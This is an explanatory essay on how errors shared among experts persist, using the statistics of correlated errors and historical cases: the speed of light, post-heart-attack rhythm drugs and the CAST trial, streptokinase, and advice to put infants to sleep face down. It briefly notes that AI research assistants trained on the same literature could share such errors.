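# Shared expert errors in medicine and science: how long they lasted, and what that suggests for AI research assistants

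## What a correlated error is and why more experts do not remove it

A correlated error is a mistake that many experts make in the same direction because they share assumptions, methods, data or training. Ordinary mistakes are as likely to fall on one side of the truth as the other, so they tend to cancel out once enough people have worked on a question. Correlated errors do not cancel, and some have lasted for decades. Most doctors once blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and most geologists of the 1930s believed that continents do not move. Journals, reviewers and repeat studies in both fields failed to correct these views for years.

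The problem has taken a new form with AI research assistants, which search literature, propose hypotheses, analyse data and write or review papers. They run on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Assistants from different companies learn from much the same published record, so a common mistake in that record could reach all of them, and a scientist who consults five might in effect be getting one opinion. The extent of this problem would have to be measured. The arithmetic behind the worry predates AI and applies to any group of advisers.

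Suppose ten members of a family weigh the same suitcase on a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too low. Their readings differ slightly because one person leans over the dial and another rounds up. Averaging the ten readings removes most of these differences, but the average is still about two kilograms too low. Because the readings agree closely, the family is probably more confident in the weight than one person with a single reading would be. They discover the error when they weigh the suitcase on a different scale at the airport. Statisticians call the two-kilogram error a shared bias, which is the part of an estimate's error that is common to everyone who makes it and that averaging cannot remove.

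### The effective number of independent opinions

Each expert's estimate can be written as a sum:

estimate = truth + shared bias + private noise

Private noise is the part of each expert's error that is unrelated to anyone else's. Let each expert's total error have variance s². (Variance is the average squared size of an error, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical size.) Let r be the fraction of this variance that comes from the shared bias. The shared part then has variance r·s² and the private part (1−r)·s², and r is also the correlation between any two experts' errors. At r = 0 the experts err independently, and at r = 1 they all make the same error. On a single question the bias is one fixed, unknown number, and its variance describes how large such biases are across many questions of the same kind.

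Now average the estimates of n experts. The shared bias is the same in every estimate, so it comes through whole. The private noises partly cancel, and averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n. Therefore

variance of the average = s²(1−r)/n + r·s²

More experts shrink the first term towards zero. The second term does not contain n at all.

A group of m fully independent experts would produce an average with variance s²/m. Setting s²/m equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the number of independent experts that the correlated group is worth:

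effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

For 100 experts with r = 0.1, the effective number of independent experts is 100/10.9, or about 9. With r = 0.5, it is about 2. As n grows, the effective number rises towards 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
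| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that when sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution, a dependent set is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources. They described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". In *Combining Overlapping Information*, the experts are dependent because they have drawn on the same information.

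How closely experts agree reflects only their private noise, because the shared bias moves all their estimates together. For 100 experts whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, a margin of error calculated from the scatter of their estimates would be about 0.07s, but the typical error of their average is about 0.71s, ten times as large.

Second, adding 900 more colleagues to those 100 experts raises the effective number of independent experts only from 1.98 to just under 2, while adding one equally skilled outsider whose errors are independent of the group's raises it to 2.98. That gain requires giving the outsider about a third of the weight when the opinions are combined, whereas a show of hands would give the outsider one vote in 101.

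The model is simplified. Real experts differ in skill and belong to schools of thought, so the correlation is higher between some pairs than others. Estimating r takes many questions with known answers; a single episode is not enough. A high r does no harm where the shared assumption is true.

### The speed of light, 1929 to 1957

The speed of light is an unusually clear example because the right answer is now known. In 1983, measurement specialists redefined the metre so that light travels at exactly 299,792.458 km/s. They based the choice on a 1972 measurement with an uncertainty of about one metre per second and on its agreement with other laboratories' results (Beauchemin and Staley 2026, in *Uncertainty*).

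Half a century earlier, the authority was Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who compiled recommended values of the physical constants for other physicists. In 1929 he recommended 299,796 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light, which was 3.5 km/s too high and so within his stated error. Albert Michelson began a new measurement in California that year but died early in the work. His collaborators Pease and Pearson finished it, with almost 3,000 observations, and published 299,774 in 1935. Anderson in 1937 and Hüttel in 1940 used a different technique, which compared light that had travelled paths of different lengths, and both got 299,771 after correction. Anderson's second attempt, in 1941, gave 299,776.

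That year Birge pooled eight results. According to Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, he weighted each by the inverse square of its probable error and obtained 299,776 ± 4 km/s. This was about 16.5 km/s too low, or four times the stated error. The earlier recommended value had been nearly right, so adding more measurements by more people had made it worse.

How unlikely a miss that large was depends on what the ±4 meant. A probable error is the margin that should contain the true value half the time, about two thirds of a standard deviation. If Birge's figure was a probable error, as his method of weighting implies, the miss was about 2.8 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 180 tries. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) counts it as four standard deviations, which would make it far rarer.

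Birge himself reviewed the episode in 1957. The eight results came from six investigators using four different methods, and they agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. A shared bias alone would not explain this, because it would shift all the results together without reducing the scatter among them. The small scatter suggests that the experimenters were steering towards one another's results. Birge passed on an explanation from his colleague Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate in physics. Lawrence said that a new apparatus has many faults and its first results lie far from the accepted value. The investigator hunts down faults until the result comes close to that value, then stops looking.

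This is one experimentalist's shrewd remark about his trade, and no one has checked it against the six investigators' notebooks. Birge's statistics also contributed to the failure. The observations of Pease and Pearson had a sharp peak and long tails, and Birge treated the tails as bad data and assigned the result an error of ±6. Isaac points out that with all the data included, the standard deviation is 13.3, which puts today's value only 1.3 standard deviations from the result. So the failure came partly from a shared bias and partly from an error bar that was too small.

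*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) reviewed historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. It compared this to the overconfidence that psychologists find when people judge their own uncertainty. One of its examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the charge of the electron, which turned out 15 years later to be off by three standard deviations because Millikan had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) plotted the recommended values of Planck's constant from 1941 onwards and found that they converged overall, but with several jumps larger than the stated uncertainties.

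A practical need to measure distances exposed the error in the speed of light. During the Second World War, the British system Oboe guided bombers by timing radar signals between the aircraft and two ground stations, and converting those times to distances required the speed of light. Its engineers found systematic discrepancies, which largely went away when they replaced the official value with 299,787.6 km/s. Carl Aslakson had the same trouble while adapting Shoran, an American radar system, for land surveys, because his radar distances did not match distances on the ground. He checked the devices and the calculations, then as a last resort worked backwards to the speed that would make the distances fit, which was 299,792.4. Mary Jane Camplair had meanwhile analysed the same kind of mismatch for the Army Map Service, and her correction implied 299,792.3. Laboratory work by Essen in 1947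 and by Bergstrand from 1948 also gave values above the official one, and by 1950 Bergstrand had 299,792.7 with a stated error of only 0.25.

### Why the usual checks miss a shared assumption

Isaac's title comes from a parable metrologists like to tell. A retired sea captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day at noon, by a watch he sets from the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun. Each man checks his time against the other's, so neither would notice if both were ten minutes out. Science has better checks, but each can become circular in the same way.

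**Peer review**, in which journal editors ask other specialists to judge a manuscript's methods and conclusions before publication, should catch faulty designs and claims that go beyond the data. But reviewers judge a method largely by the standards of their field, so if the standard method is the source of the error, they see the faulty paper as sound and any departure from the method as careless. Agley, Deemer and Allison, three health researchers writing in Sensible Medicine's *Errors in Science*, describe how an incorrect method spreads when one team publishes with it and other teams adopt it because the first team "got away with it".

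**Replication** means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds, while reproduction means re-running the study's analysis on its original data. Replication should catch flukes, and reproduction should catch calculation mistakes. Neither does much to catch a flaw in the procedure itself, because the second team repeats the flaw along with the procedure. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) argues that the closer scientists are in data, methods and collaborators, the more confident they become in each other's findings, and the weaker the evidence a successful replication provides. The replication may succeed because it copied the conditions of the first laboratory. Duede and Evans rate conceptual replication, which uses different data and different methods, as the strongest kind. They also concede that scientists need shared methods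 and training to judge and trust each other's work, so a field cannot simply make its scientists independent of one another.

Measurements of the speed of light suggest that even using different methods may not be enough. Birge's eight results came from four methods, but the investigators all expected to find the same number. Some physicists now deal with this by hiding the answer from themselves. In the muon experiment at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, an outsider shifted the experiment's clock by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data, each with a further secret shift of its own, and removed those shifts only after finalising their results. The groups could not stop at the expected value because they could not see how far their results were from it.

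**Meta-analysis** is a statistical pooling of the results of several studies of one question. Pooling reduces private noise, the first term of the formula, so it can settle questions that each study was too small to settle alone. It does not remove the second term, so the pooled result can have a narrow margin of error around a wrong value. This happened in Birge's 1941 calculation, which was in effect a meta-analysis. The pooled studies may also share a bias, even if the researchers never met, because of **publication bias**, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null or negative ones.

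Reviews of evidence can also pass on claims that the underlying studies do not support. Agley, Deemer and Allison give the example of gardening as a remedy for obesity. A 2023 synthesis reported that school gardening improved body mass index. They say that some of the studies behind this claim had not measured body mass index and others had found no change in it, and that a 2025 review then cited the synthesis as evidence of benefit. The three are severe critics of this literature, but readers can check their account against the cited studies.

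A clinical **guideline** is a set of official recommendations that a professional body or government agency issues to practitioners. Guidelines should correct the habits of individual doctors by putting the whole body of evidence before a panel. However, the panel usually consists of the field's own specialists, and the next generation learns its recommendations as part of their training. A guideline can therefore raise r. Birge's recommended values had a similar role in physics, because experimenters might stop looking for errors once their results matched those values.

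### Five dates in the life of an error

Knowing only that an error lasted thirty years is not very informative, because the delay could have happened at different stages. Doctors may have lacked contrary evidence, had it but disbelieved it, or believed it but not changed their practice. Five dates distinguish these possibilities.

| Date | What it marks | Speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Belief becomes standard | Textbooks, official bodies or most specialists adopt it | 1941 |
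| Contrary evidence appears | The first good evidence against it | 1947 |
| Decisive test | The trial, measurement or argument after which most specialists change their view | 1949–1950 |
| Official guidance changes | The responsible body revises its recommendation | 1957 |
| Practice changes | Practitioners act on the new view | 1953 |

The time to correction runs from the first good contrary evidence to changed practice or teaching, and in this case it was about six years. Scientists can stop using old values before a new one is officially adopted. In their 1953 adjustment of the constants, DuMond and Cohen discarded every value older than Aslakson's, four years before the International Scientific Radio Union officially adopted 299,792.5 km/s.

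Contrary evidence is usually the hardest of the five to assign a date to, because a result that looks correct in hindsight may have looked like an instrument error at the time. The Oboe engineers found their discrepancy during the war, before Essen published. But they had also worked out their own corrections for the effect of the atmosphere on radio waves, so they were poorly placed to insist that the accepted value for the speed of light was wrong.

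## Drugs given after a heart attack, 1970s to 1990s

In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs to steady the heartbeat, and some of those drugs made the patients more likely to die. Radar engineers had found the error in the accepted speed of light because their distance measurements did not match up, but cardiologists had no such mismatch to alert them. Heart attack patients often died of disturbed heart rhythms anyway, so a death caused by a drug looked like a death from the disease.

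### The reasoning and its untested step

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die. James Maloney, a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist, noted in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) that their risk was higher however well the heart was pumping. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed obvious that those drugs would save lives.

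Good evidence supported the claims that the beats predict death and that the drugs suppress the beats. The conclusion also depended on the claim that suppressing the beats prevents deaths, which nobody had tested in a trial large enough to show an effect on deaths. If the beats were only a sign of damaged muscle, removing them would leave the damage in place. Researchers were using heart rhythm as a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, which here was survival.

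Lignocaine (lidocaine), a local anaesthetic, shows how researchers came to judge drugs by a surrogate outcome instead of deaths. According to DeSilva (1981), doctors first accepted it because of an uncontrolled study in which treating frequent "warning arrhythmias" had completely prevented ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart pumping. DeSilva pooled six controlled trials, looking at fibrillation rather than deaths, and found that the drug did reduce fibrillation. Most of the trials had shown no such effect individually, which DeSilva attributed to small samples and inadequate doses.

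The same reasoning led researchers to neglect a treatment that works. In 1979 John Hampton's team in Nottingham found that beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, had little or no effect on arrhythmias after a heart attack. "We lost interest in these drugs," he wrote in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library. Large trials and pooled analyses later showed that beta-blockers reduce deaths.

### The lorcainide trial

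Hampton's team turned to lorcainide, a newer drug from the same family as lignocaine. They believed it could reduce deaths only if it suppressed the warning arrhythmias, so in 1980 they first tested whether it did. They estimated that about 100 patients would be enough to show a 25% fall in serious arrhythmias, but knew this was too few to show an effect on deaths. Within an hour of admission, they randomly assigned each patient to lorcainide or a placebo, and they continued the treatment for six weeks.

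Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, as researchers had hoped, but nine of the 48 patients on the drug died, against one of the 47 on placebo.

If the drug had no effect on deaths, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 65 such trials. The team put it down to chance. Hampton explains that the overall death rate, about 10%, was what they had expected, that small trials often gave confusing results, and that the deaths had no common pattern. They had also not named death in advance as an outcome. Under the rules of clinical trials, a difference in an outcome that nobody specified beforehand is only a hypothesis for another study. The rule is sensible because a trial that measures many things will find some differences by luck, but the team never ran another study to test the hypothesis.

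The Lancet and two or three cardiology journals immediately rejected the lorcainide team's paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the team moved on to clot-dissolving drugs. Cowley and colleagues finally published the paper in 1993. It attributed the delay to the manufacturer's decision, in a passage that Iain Chalmers quotes in *The lethal consequences of failing to make full use of all relevant evidence* (2007). Hampton later gave the journals a larger share of the blame. He says that prominent journals turned the paper down again in the 1990s, and that the team got it published only after adding "publication bias" to the title.

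Hampton thinks that publishing the lorcainide trial earlier would have strengthened two reviews, from 1988 and 1989, that warned of harm. But both reviews covered lignocaine, so the trial might not have qualified for either. The better argument for earlier publication is that lorcainide belonged to class IC, the same subgroup of class I rhythm drugs as encainide and flecainide. The United States approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in December 1986, while the nine deaths were still unpublished.

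### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

By then there were published reasons for doubt. A 1983 review of the trials so far had found no evidence that the rhythm drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. In 1988 MacMahon and colleagues pooled 14 trials of lignocaine. Ventricular fibrillation, the surrogate outcome, was about a third less common in patients given the drug, but their odds of early death were about a third higher, though chance could have explained the extra deaths.

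Prescriptions for encainide and flecainide were still rising, from 586,000 in 1987 to 790,000 in 1988, and about 200,000 people were on the two drugs, according to Pink Sheet's April 1989 trade report *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a planned enrolment of 4,400 patients. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had extra heartbeats that caused few or no symptoms. During a run-in period, doctors tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient to see whether any worked. Patients continued only if their arrhythmia fell by 80 to 90%, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in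 and 1,727 (75%) had responded. The trial then randomly assigned those who responded to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

The run-in made the test as favorable to the theory as possible, because every patient in the comparison had extra beats that a drug could suppress. It also excluded anyone the drugs had harmed or failed to help in the first weeks, which probably made the drugs look safer than they were.

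The trial's safety board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989, and on 20 April the investigators were told to stop giving encainide and flecainide. In the final count, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on either drug had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. After a year, 90% of the patients on the drugs were alive, compared with 95% of those on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

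Arrhythmias killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart conditions, mainly shock after a new heart attack and chronic heart failure, killed 17 and 5. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths. Fainting, new rhythm disturbances and other non-fatal events were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching treated patients closely for side effects would have had little warning.

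The trial continued with moricizine as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* (1992) describes how its organisers now sought patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped CAST-II early as well, after excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

### How fast prescribing fell, and how many people died

On 25 April 1989, five days after the investigators learned the result, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that only patients with life-threatening arrhythmias should take the two drugs. The manufacturers wrote to doctors the same day. Many doctors heard about the result from newspapers, at the same time as their patients, and Maloney reports that this angered the medical profession.

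Sales of class IC drugs fell by 75% after CAST, according to Anderson, Pratt and colleagues in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997). Sales of all class I drugs, which had been falling by 3 to 4% a year, fell by only 12% in 1990. Doctors had mostly stopped prescribing the drugs that CAST tested but kept prescribing older class I drugs, whose effect on survival no comparable trial had measured. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*, describes a slow move away from class I drugs that was still under way in the late 1990s. In Italy, Fausto Avanzini found that among 38,072 heart attack patients, the share who left hospital on a class I or class III rhythm drug fell from 11.9% in 1984–85 to 5.8% in 1991–94. He credits the trials for the fall, though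 some of it may have come before CAST.

Estimates of total deaths are much less reliable than the trial's own counts. Thomas Moore claimed in *Deadly Medicine* that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more than 50,000 people in two years while CAST was recruiting. Chalmers puts the toll at tens of thousands of Americans a year at the peak, and considers hundreds of thousands of deaths worldwide likely. *Testing Treatments* cites "one estimate" that the drugs killed more Americans each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. About 47,000 Americans died in action there, so that yearly toll would be nearly twice Moore's.

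A rough calculation gives a smaller number. CAST found about 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients in ten months, or nearly 6 per 100 in a year. If all 200,000 Americans on encainide and flecainide had faced that risk, the drugs would have caused about 12,000 deaths a year. Many of these patients were taking the drugs for other rhythm problems and had never had a heart attack, so the true figure for these two drugs could be well below that.

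Anderson and colleagues tested Moore's claim against national statistics. The coronary death rate fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no bump while the new drugs were popular, and they concluded that the data ruled out even 6,000 extra deaths a year. This is good evidence against a sudden wave of deaths. But they also found that the new drugs had not enlarged the market, so patients were largely switching from older class I drugs. If the older drugs were also killing people, the 1985 death rate would already have included those deaths, and the switch would have caused no bump. The total number of deaths caused by class I drugs is unknown.

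### Streptokinase and the cumulative meta-analysis

Cardiologists made the opposite mistake with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots that cause most heart attacks. It saves lives, but most textbooks did not mention this until the late 1980s. The evidence that the textbooks were late comes from cumulative meta-analysis, which pools all the trials again each time a new one is published.

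The calculation starts with a table for each trial. Let a be the number of deaths on the drug, b the survivors on the drug, c the deaths on the control treatment and d the survivors on the control treatment. The odds ratio is ad/bc, and a value below 1 favours the drug. For CAST it is (63 × 717)/(692 × 26), or about 2.5. One standard method pools several trials by adding up over all of them, where N is the number of patients in each trial:

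pooled odds ratio = sum of (ad/N) / sum of (bc/N)

Larger trials count for more, and the method compares patients only with others in their own trial. The analyst orders the trials by publication date and calculates the pooled odds ratio and its margin of error for the first trial, then for the first two, and so on. The analyst then looks for the first date at which the margin of error no longer includes 1.

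Chalmers reproduces an example with 17 trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack. It begins like this:

| Year | Patients in the new trial | Patients pooled so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 77 | 77 |
| 1974 | 230 | 307 |
| 1974 | 162 | 469 |
| 1977 | 3,053 | 3,522 |
| 1980 | 720 | 4,242 |
| 1980 | 111 | 4,353 |
| 1981 | 1,884 | 6,237 |

Only two of the 17 trials individually showed a statistically significant benefit. According to Chalmers, the pooled results were enough to rule out chance with confidence by 1981, but researchers had enrolled nearly 14,000 more patients in such trials by 1988.

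Lau, Antman and colleagues applied the method to 15 treatments in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992). For streptokinase, the pooled result became significant in 1973, after eight trials and 2,432 patients, with an odds ratio of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). Another 25 trials with 34,542 patients narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. Two of them were very large, the Italian trial GISSI, published in 1986, and the international trial ISIS-2, published in 1988.

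*A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations* (1992), by the same group (Antman, Lau and colleagues), compared the advice in review articles and every edition of the English-language general medical textbooks with the pooled trial evidence available at the time. Two of the group read each text and recorded its advice on each treatment. Clot-dissolving drugs were not recommended by more than half the experts until 13 years after the trials could have shown a benefit, according to the passages that Rennie and Chalmers quote in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (2009). For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin the delay was ten years, six of them after a meta-analysis had been published. Some experts also went on recommending treatments that were useless or possibly harmful.

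The 13-year figure depends on treating 1973 as the date of proof, and there are good reasons to question that. Testing the pooled result after every trial gives many chances of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced looks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that a useless drug will appear to work at least once is about 19%. Boesen and Gluud, in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (2024), a preprint, corrected for repeated testing and for differences between the trials, and found that the evidence became firm only in 1985, when the ISAM trial finished. They also doubt that the early trials should have been pooled, because some compared streptokinase with heparin, another drug that acts on clotting, and others with a placebo or no treatment. Both work at the Copenhagen unit that devised their statistical method, and they did not register their analysis in advance.

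Egger and Davey Smith (1995), in *Misleading meta-analysis*, date the strong evidence to 1977 and wide recommendation to about ten years later. The delay is about 13 years, ten years or two years, depending on how much proof a cautious doctor should have wanted. Boesen and Gluud's objection to counting from 1973 is convincing, because a doctor then could not have known that later trials would confirm the early estimate. But the slowest experts had no excuse under any of these standards. Antman and colleagues found 14 reviews that, seven years after the evidence had passed a much stricter threshold, still ignored the treatment or called it experimental.

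### The five dates

| Date | Rhythm drugs | Streptokinase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief becomes standard | 1970s: suppressing extra beats saves lives | 1970s: benefit unproven |
| Contrary evidence appears | 1980 (unpublished), 1983 (published review) | 1973, 1977 or 1985, depending on the standard of proof |
| Decisive test | April 1989 | 1986–1988 |
| Official guidance changes | April 1989, for encainide and flecainide | About 1986–1987, in most reviews and textbooks |
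| Practice changes | 1989–1990 for class IC drugs, late 1990s for older ones | Late 1980s onwards |

Correcting the error about encainide and flecainide took about six years, counted from the 1983 review to 1989. The label changed within days of the decisive result. CAST took only 22 months from its start to the decision to stop the two drugs, so much of the delay was the wait for someone to begin a trial that counted deaths.

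## Advice to put babies to sleep on their front, 1940s to 1990s

From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, doctors and child-care writers advised many parents to put their babies to sleep face down. Sleeping this way made the babies more likely to die of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death. SIDS is the sudden death of an apparently healthy baby that a full post-mortem examination cannot explain. As with the heart drugs, the advice came from plausible reasoning that nobody had tested. But researchers found this error by comparing babies who had died with babies who had not, and no randomised trial ever settled the question.

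### Where the advice came from

In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that about two-thirds of the babies whose deaths he studied as suffocations had been lying face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. A short-lived health campaign against front sleeping followed. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets. The oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet, and the babies moved if anything obstructed their breathing. Woolley also objected that the suffocation theory made parents blame themselves. His experiment tested one way front sleeping might kill, and could not show whether babies who slept on their fronts died more often.

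For *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues collected 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. One reviewer copied out the passage on sleeping position without its date, and another classified the advice. Until the mid-1950s almost every text favoured the back or the side. Then the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock, who had recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care*, recommended the front in the 1956 edition. His reasons, given in 1958, were that a baby on his back is "more likely to choke on the vomitus" and may flatten his head by always turning it to the same side.

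Many other writers repeated these arguments. Some added that front sleeping reduced wind or coughing, or made breathing easier. A parent who checked Spock against a second book could easily have found the same reasoning and taken it for confirmation. A few writers disagreed. Nelson's paediatrics textbook called sleeping position "relatively unimportant", and a 1966 guide dismissed front sleeping as "an American fashion".

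Hospitals gave the advice more weight. One mother told The Times that she had felt fairly sure she was doing the right thing with her first child because she was following what the hospital had taught her. Neonatal units still put some very premature babies on their fronts for medical reasons, according to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), but staff watch those babies constantly. The practice doesn't mean healthy babies should sleep that way at home, though it may have made the position look medically approved.

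Spock was right that sleeping on the back can flatten a baby's head. *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns* (Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar, 2022) found that the odds of a flattened skull at two to seven months were nearly three times as high in babies who slept on their backs, although the flattening is usually harmless and fades. His worry about choking was wrong. In a study of 111 newborns that the Lullaby Trust describes, those on their backs spat up milk but had no serious trouble breathing. Babies also sleep longer on their fronts, probably because the position makes them harder to rouse, so the advice seemed to work every night. The harm was much harder to see because, even at two deaths per 1,000 births, a family doctor with 50 newborns a year would have seen about one cot death in a decade.

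### Two studies by 1970

A case-control study compares people who have suffered an outcome (the cases) with similar people who have not (the controls). Here the cases were babies who had died, so if front sleeping is harmful, a larger share of them than of the living babies should have slept on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues screened 2,897 abstracts, found 40 studies with usable data, and pooled them in order of publication, using the cumulative method that Lau and Antman had applied to heart attack treatments.

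Two studies came out by 1970. Carpenter and Shaddick's covered London, and Froggatt's covered Northern Ireland.

| | Babies who died: front / back | Living babies: front / back | Odds ratio, front against back |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1958–61 | 25% / 20% of 107 | 11% / 45% of 183 | about 5.1 |
| Northern Ireland, 1965–67 | 7% / 11% of 139 | 4% / 35% of 143 | about 5.6 |

The odds ratios in the last column follow from the percentages, as (25 × 45)/(20 × 11) does for London. Gilbert and colleagues report a pooled odds ratio of only 2.93 for 1970 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47) and do not explain the difference. The interval is wide partly because they allowed for the variation among all 24 studies that recorded the back and the side separately, most of which came later.

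The 1970 figure depends on two studies, and both had weaknesses. In London, coroners recorded the position in which they found the dead babies, while health visitors (nurses who visit families at home) recorded how living babies usually slept. A baby may move before it dies, so the two records are not really comparable. Froggatt had the usual position for both groups, but he doubted his result because it disappeared when he used the position in which the dead babies were found. Front sleeping was also rare, with only about ten of his dead babies and six of his living ones sleeping that way. Both studies are better evidence that the back was safe than that the front was dangerous. When Gilbert and colleagues compared the front with all other positions together, the difference did not become statistically significant until 1986, with five studies.

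No one could have done this calculation in 1970 either, because Carpenter did not publish his figures for the separate positions until 1972. He published them as a bar chart, so Gilbert's team had to get the actual numbers from him.

In 1972 there was not enough evidence to tell parents that front sleeping kills, but there was enough to stop recommending it. The only data pointed to harm, the argument for front sleeping was theoretical, and putting babies on their backs took no extra money or effort. Waiting for certainty would have meant waiting indefinitely. Priyadarshi and colleagues later pooled 26 studies of 59,332 infants and found that back sleeping roughly halved the odds of SIDS, but they still graded the evidence as low or very low in certainty, largely because nobody had randomised the babies.

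### Why nobody added the studies up

Froggatt's figures appeared in the proceedings of a 1969 conference in Washington State, which adopted the term SIDS. Bergman, Beckwith and Ray edited the proceedings, so they had access to his figures when they helped write a 1972 paper on a large American series in which 85% of the SIDS victims had been found on their fronts. The paper described this as similar to the position of babies in the community, but gave no figures for living babies. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that this claim discouraged further research.

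British officials had been pursuing other explanations. *Ignored Disease or Diagnostic Dustbin?* (Ferguson, 2015) describes a Ministry of Health enquiry that ran from the 1950s to 1964 and gathered details of each death, including the position of the body. The enquiry was apparently the source of Carpenter's cases. Its final report recommended hard pillows, breastfeeding for the first two weeks and a change in the treatment of cows' milk. The Medical Research Council then concentrated on the theory that babies died of an allergic reaction to inhaled milk, but struggled to find researchers willing to work on it. Mavis Gunther, who had studied the theory, complained that the council had "cornered the subject into absolute immobility".

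The new diagnosis may have delayed the correction further. It spared parents blame and suspicion, but John Emery, a Sheffield pathologist, pointed out that a syndrome of unknown origin also gave health authorities "no basis for prevention". It also made the statistics harder to interpret. Recorded SIDS in England and Wales rose from 0.3 to 2.0 deaths per 1,000 births between 1971 and 1988. Experts attributed the rise to doctors relabelling deaths they had once blamed on respiratory disease. Much of it was relabelling, which made it hard to see that more babies were also dying this way. Clear evidence of a true increase came only in the 1990s.

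Between 1970 and 1986 nobody published a study of the effect of sleeping position, although several teams had the data. British researchers interviewed families in 1976–79 and published the results on position in 1988. An American team with data on 757 deaths from 1978–79 published in 1992. A literature search in 1980, by a person or software, could not have found those results.

The advice may also have made its own harm harder to detect. Well-off, careful families, whose babies were already at low risk, were the most likely to follow it, which made front sleeping look safer than it was. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. The pooled odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. To explain the difference, Gilbert's team also suggests that bereaved parents may have misreported using the position doctors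 then considered harmful, and that studies that found harm in the recommended position may have been less likely to be published. If the healthy adopter effect is real, it is a serious problem for observational studies of health advice.

### The studies of the 1980s and the campaigns

In the late 1980s researchers in several countries produced results that were much harder to dismiss. In the Netherlands, 86% of babies who died had slept on their fronts, compared with 62% of living babies. Gilbert coordinated a study in Avon, in south-west England, in which interviewers visited bereaved families within days. Of the 67 babies who died, 93% had slept on their fronts, compared with 58% of 131 living babies of the same age and area. A Tasmanian team avoided the problem of faulty memory by recording the sleeping position of high-risk babies at one month old and then following them. Only 15 of these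 babies had died by the first report, but 60% of those had slept on their fronts, compared with 33% of the rest. Susan Beal, an Australian researcher, published the first overview of the studies in a 1988 letter to the Lancet.

Many professionals were still unconvinced. For *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes*, Hilliard, Jenkins and colleagues (2007) searched British newspapers and nursing journals from the period. They found a 1989 article that dismissed the link between front sleeping and cot death as not "statistically proven", and a senior official of the Health Visitors' Association who called the new advice "an anathema to many health professionals". Nurses who had trained since the 1960s found the advice hard to accept. Leading British experts reportedly changed their minds in June 1991, at a conference in Rouen, after hearing that deaths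 in New Zealand had dropped as parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their front. The UK's national "Back to Sleep" campaign began that winter.

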